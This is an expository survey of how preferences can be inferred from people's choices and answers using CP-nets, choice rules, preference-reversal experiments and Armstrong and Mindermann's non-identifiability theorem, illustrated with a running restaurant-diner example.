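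If we assume that people choose the best available outcome, we can learn a lot from their choices when the menus are simple. Laing describes a method by Siler (2017) for learning from statements such as "when the dish had to be meat, the best outcome was meat-red-terrace". Suppose our diner takes fish-white-terrace when everything is available, and meat-red-terrace when there is no fish. The wine changed, so the preference over wines must depend on another variable, its parent. The place was the same both times, so the parent must be the dish. These two orders fill in all four rows, whereas the interview took seven questions. But if the terrace had also been closed on the second evening, the change of place could explain the change of wine just as well as the change of dish, and the learner might draw the wrong arrow. The method also needs menus that result from fixing some variables and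 leaving the rest free, and Laing objects that real menus often don't have that form.

A more cautious rule is that people choose something undominated, meaning that nothing else on the menu is better. Then we learn only that the diner doesn't prefer meat-red-terrace to what they chose. This rule suits people with incomplete preferences. Choices between swaps remain informative as long as the tables have no blanks or ties, because one of the two outcomes must then be better. But the rule is hard to refute, because someone with no preferences at all obeys it whatever they choose.

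We could also assume that people try to choose the best option but sometimes make mistakes. If the diner picks the worse of two dinners 20% of the time, and we thought either preference equally likely beforehand, one choice gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, that they prefer the dinner they took.

Lastly, people may simply choose better things more often. A common version of this is the logit rule, which gives each option *o* a utility *U*(*o*) and makes the probability of choosing it

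exp(*U*(*o*)) / Σ exp(*U*(*o′*)),

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. Unlike a fixed error rate, this makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. With two options whose utilities are 6 and 5, the person takes the better one 73% of the time. If the utilities are 12 and 9, they do so 95% of the time.

The rules differ most clearly when the diner faces the same menu a week later and makes the opposite choice:

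| Choice rule | After choosing fish-red-indoors | After choosing meat-red-terrace a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | They prefer fish-red-indoors | Contradiction, unless the two are tied or preferences changed |
| Takes something undominated | They don't prefer meat-red-terrace | They prefer neither |
| Takes the best, with 20% errors | 4 to 1 that they prefer fish-red-indoors | Even odds |
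| Takes better things more often | They probably choose fish-red-indoors more often | No evidence either way |

### When the menu changes

Rules about probabilities must also specify what happens when an option disappears. Suppose the diner eats on the terrace 100 times, with both dishes and both wines always available. The diner orders fish with white 40 times, fish with red 30 times, meat with red 20 times and meat with white 10 times. Then the restaurant runs out of white wine.

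Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, discuss two relevant conditions. One is a version of the weak axiom for probabilities. White accounted for 50% of the orders, so under this condition, when white is no longer available, the share of any remaining dinner can't fall and can rise by at most 50 percentage points. Fish with red had 30% of orders, so it must end up with between 30% and 80%.

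The psychologist Duncan Luce's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is far stricter. It requires the ratio between how often two options are chosen to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Our diner ordered fish with red 30 times and meat with red 20 times, so without white wine the shares must be exactly 60% and 40%. The logit rule always satisfies this condition, but our diner might well not. If the dish in each order stays the same and only the wine changes, the 40 orders of fish with white become fish with red, the 10 of meat with white become meat with red, and the shares are 70% and 30%. An observer who relied on Luce's condition would underestimate how much this diner cares about fish.

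Yang and Brandenburger arrange such rules in a hierarchy. The strictest level contains people who always choose the same thing from a given menu and satisfy the weak axiom. The level above it contains people whose choice probabilities follow Luce's condition. The next level allows any mixture of consistent choosers, as if the diner drew one of several rankings from a hat each evening. The top level also allows the mixture to have negative weights. When the set of options is finite and every menu is possible, any behaviour fits this level, so an observer who assumes nothing stricter can't rule anything out.

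### Seven orders of white

Errors are easiest to handle when we watch the same decision many times. Suppose the diner picks the wine they like less with probability 0.2, independently each time. They have ordered fish ten times, seven times with white wine and three times with red.

If they prefer white, the probability of this record is 0.8⁷ × 0.2³. If they prefer red, it is 0.2⁷ × 0.8³. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.8/0.2)⁷⁻³ = 4⁴ = 256, so if the odds were even to begin with, they are now 256 to 1 in favour of white.

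Now suppose we learn that red was sold out on five of the seven occasions when the diner ordered white. The diner would have ordered white on those evenings whatever they preferred, so we have to discard those five orders. That leaves two orders of white and three of red. The odds on white are now 4²⁻³ = 1/4, or 4 to 1 in favour of red. The conclusion has reversed because we learned more about what was available, even though the orders are the same.

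Even with a full menu, the figure of 256 depends on the error rate. If the diner picks the wrong wine 40% of the time, the odds for white over red fall to about 5 to 1. The odds also depend on which explanations we compare. A diner who doesn't care about the wine and orders at random would produce any particular sequence of ten orders with probability 0.5¹⁰. At the original error rate, the record favors a preference for white over indifference by only 1.7 to 1. It is therefore strong evidence against a preference for red but hardly any evidence against indifference.

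It also matters whether the choices are independent. Perhaps the diner usually repeats their last order, and ordered white seven times in a row and then red three times. If they thought about the wine only twice, we have one decision for white and one for red, so the odds are even.

### Laing's learner

Laing's method learns a whole network from a history of choices. It assumes that people choose better outcomes more often but don't always choose the best one. Their preferences don't have to fit a CP-net exactly. Laing gives the example of someone who prefers rock to country music but puts on country to study. Studying isn't one of the variables, so the method treats those choices as noise.

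The method also assumes that every outcome is available at every choice, that each outcome has a fixed probability of being chosen, and that the choices are independent. People rarely watch the same film ten times, so Laing lets outcomes stand for categories, such as British crime series. Each variable has two values.

The learner works as follows:

1. It gives every outcome a starting count of 0.01 and adds the number of times the person chose it. From these counts it gets a probability distribution over the person's long-run choice frequencies, called a Dirichlet distribution. The small starting count means that the learner never treats an outcome as impossible just because nobody has chosen it yet.
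2. It scores each possible table row. Let **u** be a combination of parent values, let *x* and *x′* be the two values of the variable, and let *p* be the long-run frequency of an outcome. The score of the row "given **u**, *x* ≻ *x′*" is the probability that Σ *p*(**u***x***w**) > Σ *p*(**u***x′***w**), where the sums run over all combinations **w** of the other variables.
3. It scores a table by the probability that all its rows are right at once, which it estimates by random sampling. The score of a network is the product of its tables' scores.
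4. It starts with no arrows and considers every way of adding or removing one arrow without making a cycle. For each, it finds the tables with the best score. It makes the change that multiplies the network's score by the most, and repeats this until no worthwhile change remains. An arrow has to improve the score by a set percentage to earn its place.

The 100 dinners on the terrace show how this can find an arrow and its direction. Without any arrows, the wine table scores only 50%, because white and red have 50 orders each. With an arrow from dish to wine, the learner compares the wines separately for each dish. White leads by 40 to 30 with fish, which gives that row a score of about 89%, and red leads by 20 to 10 with meat, which gives about 97%. The whole table scores 86%, so the arrow is well worth adding. An arrow from wine to dish would lower the dish table's score from almost 100%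 to about 92%. Fish leads meat by 70 to 30 overall, but a table split by wine would also depend on fish's lead among the red-wine dinners, which is only 30 to 20.

The sums in step 2 are a compromise, because checking every swap would take far too long. A row of a CP-net covers each swap separately, but the learner only compares the totals for each value. If the diner usually drinks white with fish on the terrace but red with fish indoors, and mostly sits on the terrace, a row for white can still score well.

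The choice rule strongly affects the learner's confidence. For the diner who ordered white with fish seven times out of ten, this rule gives the row "white ≻ red" a score of 91%, or about 10 to 1, whereas the rule with 20% errors gave 256 to 1. But the learner cannot record that red was sold out, so it would still give white 91%, even though the five orders that involved a real choice give white a probability of only 31%.

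The starting count also matters when there is very little data. With Laing's starting count of 0.01, the learner gives the row for white a probability of about 99% after a single order of fish with white and none with red. With a starting count of 1 per outcome, the probability would be 69%, which seems more reasonable. Laing chose 0.01 arbitrarily, had no time to test alternatives, and lists testing them as future work.

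### How well it recovers a network

Laing tested the learner on simulated people, 100 with five variables and 100 with ten. Each had a randomly generated CP-net and a ranking that fitted it. The simulation gave the lowest-ranked outcome a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on, and drew choices in proportion to the weights. The learner saw between 50 and 1,000 choices per person. These are its best average results on each measure, without random restarts:

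| Measure | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps ranked as in the true network | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| Preferences entailed by the true network that the learned one also entails | 73.2% | 32.2% |
| … that the learned one contradicts | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| … that the learned one leaves unranked | 23.0% | 66.0% |
| Pairs in the person's full ranking that are consistent with the learned network | 96.8% | 98.8% |

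The last line measures what Laing was aiming for, but its figures are high partly because a network can't contradict a pair that it leaves unranked. The ten-variable networks left two thirds of the true network's preferences unranked, so they score better than the five-variable ones although the learner recovered much less of them. The first line is a more demanding measure because every network ranks every swap. Guessing would get half of the swaps right, so 73% shows that the learner found a good deal of the true network, but not most of it. With ten variables there are 1,024 outcomes, so even 1,000 choices amount to less than one per outcome.

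The same effect appears when Laing compares the networks with 250 new choices. For ten variables, the learned networks were consistent with about 87% of pairs and the true networks with 72%. Most outcomes never occur among the 250 choices, so many pairs are tied in frequency, and any network that ranks one outcome of a tied pair above the other gets that pair wrong. The true networks rank more pairs, so they get more of these wrong. High agreement with future choices is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right network.

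The method is also slow. With the best settings, learning took about 39 seconds for five variables and 23.5 minutes for ten. Starting from several random graphs hardly improved the results, and 30 starts took about 85 hours for ten variables. Laing thinks going far beyond 15 variables will probably require a new way to estimate the scores.

The simulated people also obeyed the learner's assumptions exactly. Every outcome was always available, preferences never changed, and better outcomes were always more likely to be chosen. The experiment tested the method only under those conditions, so we don't know how well it would work with real customers. Laing suggests trying it on the gaming platform Steam, using hours played as the record of choices.

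### Networks built from past selections

In *Constructing CP-nets from Users Past Behaviors*, Khoshkangini, Pini and colleagues had already built CP-nets for recommender systems from people's past choices, without asking users for any input. Their method uses Bayesian networks, which are graphs that record how the probability of one variable depends on others, as an intermediate step.

As Laing describes it, the method starts with a target variable to predict, such as the title of a film, and keeps the features that carry the most information about it. It puts the most informative feature at the root of the graph and the target at the bottom, then searches for the Bayesian network that best fits the remaining features in between. The method then turns each probability table into a preference table by ranking the values from most to least probable. If someone watches comedies 60% of the time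 and thrillers 40% under some condition, the row for that condition becomes comedy ≻ thriller.

Laing finds the target variable odd because a film's title already determines its genre and year, and because a network of titles the user has watched can't recommend a new film. The more serious objection is to the arrows, because statistical dependence is symmetric, unlike preferential dependence.

Two Bayesian networks fit the 100 dinners perfectly, but only one matches our diner's preferences. That network has an arrow from dish to wine, and its most probable values are fish, white with fish, and red with meat. The other has the arrow reversed, with white and red equally probable and fish more probable than meat with either wine. A CP-net made from it would record no preference about wine. A search that judges networks by how well they fit the data can't distinguish the two, but Laing's score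 can.

Khoshkangini, Pini and Rossi apply the approach to players of a gamified system, which motivates users with points and challenges, in a later paper, *Constructing CP-Nets from Users Past Selection* (2019). They choose the Bayesian network using several information criteria, which favour a good fit and penalise complexity. The penalty may remove unnecessary arrows, but it doesn't help determine which way an arrow points in a case like the dinners, where both networks are equally complex.

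Another option is to learn a lexicographic preference tree, which compares outcomes on the most important variable first and uses the next only to break a tie. In *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin learn these trees from products that people selected in online configurators. Their learner searches for a tree that ranks the selected products as high as possible. Such a tree could record that the dish matters more than the table, which our diner's choice of fish-red-indoors revealed but a CP-net had to leave out. But the model assumes that the diner has a strict order of importance, which many people may not have.

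### How people read each other's choices

People infer each other's preferences from choices all the time, apparently without much difficulty. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) propose that people do this by working backwards through a choice rule. Their model assumes that an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its parts, and that people choose by the logit rule. The observer then uses Bayes's rule to revise beliefs about the utilities after each observed choice.

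Suppose every sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to someone, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so we expect sweet X to be worth 1.40. If the person chooses X over A, our estimate rises to 1.51. If they choose X over both A and B, the estimate rises to 1.56. If they choose a bag with X and A over a bag with only B, it rises to only 1.45, because they may have wanted A or just more sweets. If every bag contains X, the estimate stays at 1.40.

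To test the model, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 such choices. About half the students saw bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The others saw sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate X. For the sweets, the rank correlation between the model and the students' average ranking was 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. For the shocks, it was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model used how tolerable X was in itself or compared with the other shocks. The students also agreed less with each other about the shocks.

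Simpler models did much worse. One used only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best, and its correlation with the students' judgments about the sweets was −0.51. It wrongly counts taking the only available bag as strong evidence of a preference, because that choice was certain. Another used only how surprising the choice was, and its correlation was 0.74. The students seem to have considered both what the person would do if they liked X and what they would have done anyway. The same comparison required us to discard the evenings when red was sold out.

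In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants didn't expect people to choose perfectly, which fits the logit rule better than a rule without errors. But these findings concern how observers interpret choices, and observers can agree on a choice rule that the people they are watching don't follow. The cards also supplied much of what a real observer lacks, including the full menu and the relevant variables. The model's utilities are additive, so it can't represent someone who likes red wine with meat but not with fish.

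## Checking whether people's answers and choices fit the model

The students who ranked cards about sweets expected other people to choose by a certain rule. We can find out only by experiment whether people choose or answer by the rules these methods assume. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, though very few had CP-nets in mind.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

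In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets were worth just under $4 on average.

After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet was rare, and 83% of students never did it.

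Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In a later experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after long individual instructions. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and another five sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough, but have no such starting point when they choose between bets. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the prizes affected only their prices. One student said that the tasks gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

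These reversals can cost money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but settled on prices of 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about a scheme like this, and two refused to change anything.

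The effect extends beyond students. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that, for one pair of bets there, 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then listed thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the studies, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in an online shop or a one-off interview.

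### Random mistakes don't explain it

A natural reply is that people make mistakes, and that a good statistical model can allow for them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the simplest version. Suppose that a proportion *p* of answers would favour the safe bet if nobody made mistakes, and that people choose the wrong bet with probability *r*. The proportion who choose the safe bet is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = ½ + (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*r*).

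If *r* is less than a half, mistakes pull a majority towards 50% but can't turn it into a minority. The same holds for prices, whatever their own error rate. So whichever bet wins in the choices should also win in the prices, but in all three experiments it didn't:

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices | 51% | 12% |
| 66 students, buying prices | 53% | 39% |
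| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 57% | 30% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore rejected the model. The first row alone wouldn't quite justify this, because 51% is close to half. If nearly everyone preferred the long shot but chose almost at random, the results would look similar. But people who choose at random shouldn't feel strongly about their choices, and these students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The ratings were just as high when the students reversed.

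Random mistakes are an even less plausible explanation for the results of a study that Slovic describes. Respondents chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved, and 67% chose that one. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. An error rate below one half cannot explain the difference between 67% and 4%.

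Better models can include a bias as well as random error, for instance by assuming that people overprice long shots. But someone has to discover the bias first, which means asking about the same options in at least two ways. Even a thousand selling prices would not reveal that people's choices imply the opposite preference.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar or complicated decision have no existing ranking of the options. They look for a reason to prefer one, and different questions suggest different reasons. When asked to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, people tend to choose the air because the reasons for it are nobler. When asked for prices, they tend to value the computer more because computers usually have prices. In one experiment,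 41% of respondents reversed their preference in this way.

How much trouble this causes for CP-nets depends on the kind of question people are asked. Slovic and two colleagues looked for the source of the reversals by also having people compare each bet with a sum of money. Only 10% of the reversals involved choices that formed a cycle. The other 90% arose because prices and choices disagreed, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. These results are fairly reassuring for methods that use only comparisons, but they cast doubt on the numbers in a UCP-network, because people must make the same sort of judgment to supply them as they do to set a price.

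Swaps should be the safest questions because they don't require people to weigh one attribute against another. In the road safety problem, the form of the question changed how heavily people weighed lives against money. A diner comparing fish-red-indoors with meat-red-terrace has to weigh the dish against the table in a similar way. Slovic reports that people give the more important attribute extra weight when they choose, so the diner may choose by the dish and still name a figure for the terrace that implies the opposite preference. The pairs that a CP-net leaves incomparable are therefore the ones where the answer is most likely to depend on how the question is asked. This is an inference from experiments on other tasks, none of which involved filling in a preference table.

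If people construct their preferences, an interviewer may help create the network they set out to record. Slovic quotes a suggestion that people who survey values should work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping respondents build a view they can defend. This approach seems right for the physician who is designing a record that will be used for years. It is less suitable for a shop that wants to predict what customers will buy when nobody is interviewing them.

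### Whether to trust words or choices

Researchers first elicited CP-nets by asking people directly about their preferences, but psychologists have doubts about this method. Allen and colleagues cite findings that people's stated preferences often conflict with their choices, and that thinking about the reasons for a preference often makes people less satisfied with their choice.

But choices have faults too, and the same paper lists some of them. People click on the wrong item, pick a meal that a guest will also enjoy, or want a change from yesterday. Slovic also warns that calling the long shot overpriced in a reversal does not mean that the choice showed the true preference and the price distorted it.

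Allen and colleagues report another study in which consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them a few minutes later. The ratings disagreed with the ranking in 68% of cases. The inconsistency may be smaller than this suggests, because a single pair in the wrong order is enough to make two rankings disagree. If people were unsure only about neighbours in their ranking, and switched each of the nine neighbouring pairs 12% of the time, we would expect 1 − 0.88⁹ = 68% of rankings to change.

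So neither kind of evidence is automatically reliable. It makes sense to ask questions in the form closest to how the network will be used. If the network will be used to pick dinners, the questioner should show the diner dinners, ask which they would take, and leave prices out.

### How much of this tests CP-nets

Very little of the evidence tests whether people's answers and choices fit a CP-net. The work on bets tests whether different ways of asking give the same ordering. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, ran three experiments on whether choices between gambles are transitive. Every CP-net without cycles requires transitivity, but so do many other models. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* comes closer, with data on personal computers. Two thirds of the participants used some rule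 that takes attributes in order of importance, but only one in five used the standard version. This casts doubt on the simplest lexicographic trees but doesn't show whether a CP-net would have fitted better.

There is little direct evidence, and it is recent. Michael and Papageorgiou (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, call theirs the first empirical investigation of an algorithm for learning CP-nets, fourteen years after CP-nets appeared. In a master's thesis at the Open University of Cyprus, *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη* ("Representing users' real preferences in conditional preference networks"), Zitis (2018) reports that the learner did considerably worse when Papageorgiou used human data than it had in the earlier experiments. Papageorgiou suspected that people weren't choosing consistently, and those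 who took part a second time did make different choices. But the options were images that often looked alike, because some of the variables overlapped, and this may have confused people. The poor result could be due to unreliable answers, badly chosen variables or preferences that no CP-net fits.

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, argue that only controlled experiments on people can separate such explanations. Researchers usually support a preference model by showing that it predicts a set of past choices. Allen and colleagues object that these researchers may introduce bias when they clean the data, mistake correlation for causation, or test the model in a different context from the one that produced the data. They propose a detailed experiment to test whether people's preferences are consistent with a given mathematical model, and discuss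 the statistical, psychological and ethical difficulties. The paper does not report how many people a CP-net fits. A year later, Allen's tutorial slides still listed the lack of any CP-net databases as one of the field's problems.

A small direct test can use three two-valued variables, which have twelve swaps that a diner can answer in a few minutes. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of answers, and only 488 of them fit a CP-net without cycles, one for each possible network. Someone who answered at random would therefore pass only 12% of the time. With four variables there are 32 swaps, and a random answerer would pass about once in 8,900 attempts. The model rules out most sets of answers, so the test could show that it doesn't fit. But a diner whose preferences fit a CP-net perfectly could also fail by making a slip.

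### What random errors do to a network

Suppose the diner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently for each question. The probability that all four rows of the dinner network are right is 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If the questioner asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, a row is right when at least two answers are, which has probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

All four rows are then right with probability 0.972⁴ = 0.89. Larger networks need more repetition, as the last column shows for the 35 rows that ten variables with up to two parents can require:

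| Times asked | One row right | All 4 rows right | All 35 rows right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 99% | 91% |

Asking 35 questions seven times each requires 245 answers, which few shoppers would tolerate. The questioner can save effort by asking each question twice, and a third time only if the first two answers differ. This gives the same result as taking the majority of three answers, and takes 2.18 questions per row on average.

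Some errors also matter less than others. To recommend a dinner when everything is available, the forward sweep uses only the dish row, the place row and the wine row for fish, so a mistake about wine with meat matters only when fish is unavailable. The recommendation is right with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 if each question is asked once, and 0.92 if each is asked three times.

These figures are correct only if the diner's errors are independent, with a 10% chance of a mistake each time a question is asked. The same overall error rate could also come from a diner who always answers nine questions in ten correctly and always gets the tenth wrong, perhaps because they misunderstand "all else being equal" or want to please the host. If each row has a 10% chance of being one they always get wrong, the probability that all four rows are right is 0.66, however often the questioner asks.

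When a person is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, repeating the question and taking the majority answer makes an error more likely. If a guest prefers the more expensive wine but politely names the cheaper one 60% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 65% of the time with three askings and 71% with seven. The student with the long shot is a real example. He priced it above the safe bet all three times, at 500, 650 and 550 against 400, but chose the safe bet all three times.

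### Four checks

A practitioner who has built a network can test it on the person it describes. Each check puts a different assumption at risk:

| Check | What failure looks like | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question | The same two dinners get different answers | The person has a stable preference and reports it reliably |
| Change an irrelevant variable | The answer changes along with that variable, more often than on plain repetition | Conditional preferential independence, so the variable may be a missing parent |
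| Predict unseen swaps | More wrong predictions than the person's own error rate explains | The tables and arrows, or the learner's limit on parents |
| Compare statements with choices | The person says one thing and picks another | The rule for interpreting statements, the rule for interpreting choices, or both |

Repeating questions comes first because the other checks need an estimate of the error rate. If the error rate is *e*, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 18% when *e* is 10%. So a questioner who sees 18% of answers change can estimate the error rate at 10%. Four repeated questions are too few for this estimate, since a diner with that error rate has a 55% chance of changing at least one answer. Leaving some time between the two askings and mixing in other questions helps, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

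If the preferred wine changes when the questioner moves the table from the terrace to indoors, that may be another slip. With a 10% error rate, the two answers differ 82% of the time if the table really matters and 18% of the time if it doesn't. One changed pair of answers multiplies the odds that the table matters by about 4.6, and two changed pairs multiply them by about 21. The questioner should also vary things that no network would include, such as which wine they mention first. If this changes the answers, adding a parent won't help, because the problem is how the question is asked.

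For the third check, the questioner holds back some swaps and predicts the diner's answers before asking. If the diner errs 10% of the time, even a perfect network should get only about 18 of 20 unseen swaps right, and it would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score of 14 therefore suggests that something is wrong, even though it is better than guessing. A few pairs joined by a flipping sequence, such as fish-red-terrace and meat-white-indoors, are also worth including. If the diner agrees with every step of the sequence but rejects its conclusion, their preferences may not be transitive.

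Zitis's thesis is built around the fourth check. Participants drew their own CP-nets with a computer program, then chose among images, and Zitis compared the choices with the networks. If the diner says they prefer white wine with fish and then orders red, the questioner can't tell from the mismatch alone which to believe, so the obvious next step is to ask what happened that evening. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a similar approach, in which a system learns a model from a user's behaviour, explains it to the user, and revises it in response to feedback until the user is satisfied. However, an agreeable user may accept a plausible explanation that is wrong, so it is better to get the person's own statement before showing them what their choices imply.

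### When the questions change the person

The checks assume that the diner's preferences stay fixed during questioning. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this is a mistake and that asking about a preference influences how it forms. They rely on earlier research showing that after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers.

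This undermines the first check in particular. A diner with no view about wine says "white" because they have to say something, and then starts to think of themselves as someone who drinks white with fish. When asked again, they say "white" and mean it. The answers agree perfectly, although the preference didn't exist before the interview. The network then correctly describes what the diner wants now, which may be all that a restaurant needs, but not what they wanted when they walked in.

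Kanwal and Tran focus mainly on AI systems that interact with people for a long time. Most work on AI alignment, which tries to make such systems act as people want, treats preferences as a target to infer and satisfy. But a recommender that keeps suggesting the terrace may make a diner insist on it, and its predictions will then improve because the diner has changed. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it influences preferences over time, and want people to be able to endorse the changes on reflection. The evidence they cite on survey questions and single choices is good support for the claim that asking can change a preference, but weaker support for claims about how far a particular AI system changes people over months.

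*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deliberately uses the influence that questions have on answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. Like any method of this kind, it assumes a choice rule. The paper tries to make people follow that rule more closely in three ways: showing them the quantities the rule depends on, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. The aim was to change how people turned their goals into answers without changing the goals.

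For a CP-net, the equivalent would be to teach the diner what "all else being equal" means before asking about the dish. This seems reasonable, but it changes what the checks can prove. If a trained diner passes all four, the choice rule holds for people with that training, and the result doesn't carry over to records of past orders by untrained diners.

A person can answer a question for the first time only once, so to test whether an interview changes people's answers, a questioner can split a group at random and ask half about the wine at the start and half at the end. If 60% prefer white with fish when the question comes first and 80% when it comes last, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, then the questions before it changed some people's answers. The comparison doesn't show whose answers changed, so the questioner can't use it to correct anyone's network, but it is a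 reason to shorten the interview or change its order.

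## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

All these checks compare part of a person's behaviour with the rest of it, so someone could pass every one and still have preferences quite unlike those in the network. A person's preferences, *P*, and choice rule, *c*, together produce what they say and do, and we observe only the result, *c*(*P*). Working out *P* from this is like working out one of two whole numbers when we know only that they multiply to make 12. The number could be 3, but it could also be 2 or 6.

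### A diner who always takes the worst

Suppose we reverse every row of the dinner network:

| Variable | When | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | always | fish ≻ meat | meat ≻ fish |
| Wine | the dish is fish | white ≻ red | red ≻ white |
| Wine | the dish is meat | red ≻ white | white ≻ red |
| Place | always | terrace ≻ indoors | indoors ≻ terrace |

Our usual diner has the original network and takes the best dinner on the menu, while a contrary diner has the reversed network and takes the worst. Both order fish with white wine on the terrace when everything is available, and meat with red wine on the terrace when there is no fish.

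The two diners agree on every other menu too. An improving swap for one is a worsening swap for the other, so reversing a flipping sequence for one diner gives a flipping sequence for the other. Whenever the original network entails that one dinner is better than another, the reversed network entails that it is worse. The same six pairs of dinners are incomparable in both networks. If our usual diner has a full ranking that settles those pairs, we can give the contrary diner the reverse of that ranking.

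An interview won't expose the contrary diner if they also name the dinner they like less whenever asked, because their answers will produce the original four rows.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't let us determine preferences from behaviour alone either. In the earlier example, seven orders of white out of ten favoured a preference for white by 256 to 1, at an error rate of 20%. But someone who prefers red and orders the wrong wine 80% of the time is as likely to produce that record as someone who prefers white and errs 20% of the time. The record favoured white only because we assumed that the diner usually orders the wine they prefer. The logit rule has a similar problem, because reversing the utilities predicts the same choices if we assume that people choose an option more often the lower its utility.

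The two explanations make all the same predictions, so no data will ever change their relative probability. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about scientific theories. Either explanation can be used to predict the diner's orders, but the choice between them matters for a program that orders on the diner's behalf. The program will choose fish with white wine on the terrace if it uses the original network, and meat with white wine indoors if it uses the reversed one.

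### Why it doesn't help to consider only CP-nets

Requiring preferences to fit a CP-net does not rule out the contrary diner, because reversing every preference in a CP-net's tables gives another CP-net with the same arrows and the same number of rows. If the original has no cycles, neither does the reversed one. The 488 possible networks for three two-valued variables form 244 such pairs. Even if we knew the graph, we would still have to choose between the two sets of tables.

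We can also reverse only some of the rows. Suppose someone would enjoy red wine with fish and white with meat, but always orders the wine they think a knowledgeable person would order. They make the same choices as our usual diner, although both wine rows are reversed. Such people are probably common. The network has four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to reverse some, all or none of them. For each, we can describe a choice rule that leads to the same orders.

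At the extreme, the choice rule could be "order what our usual diner would order, whatever you prefer", which is compatible with all 488 networks.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result and ask whether favouring simple explanations can get around it. They study this because an AI system may have to learn what people want by watching them, and people don't always act in their own interests.

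A reward function *R* describes a person's preferences by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p*, which is a choice rule in our terms, turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's actual policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer already knows *π* and the person's environment perfectly, so watching for longer adds no information.

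The theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = *π*. This holds because *p* can ignore the reward function and always return *π*. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This can lead a program that acts on someone's behalf to choose badly. Suppose one dish is worth 1 to the diner and the other −1, and the program cannot tell which is which. If it picks a dish, it may lose 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the program does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

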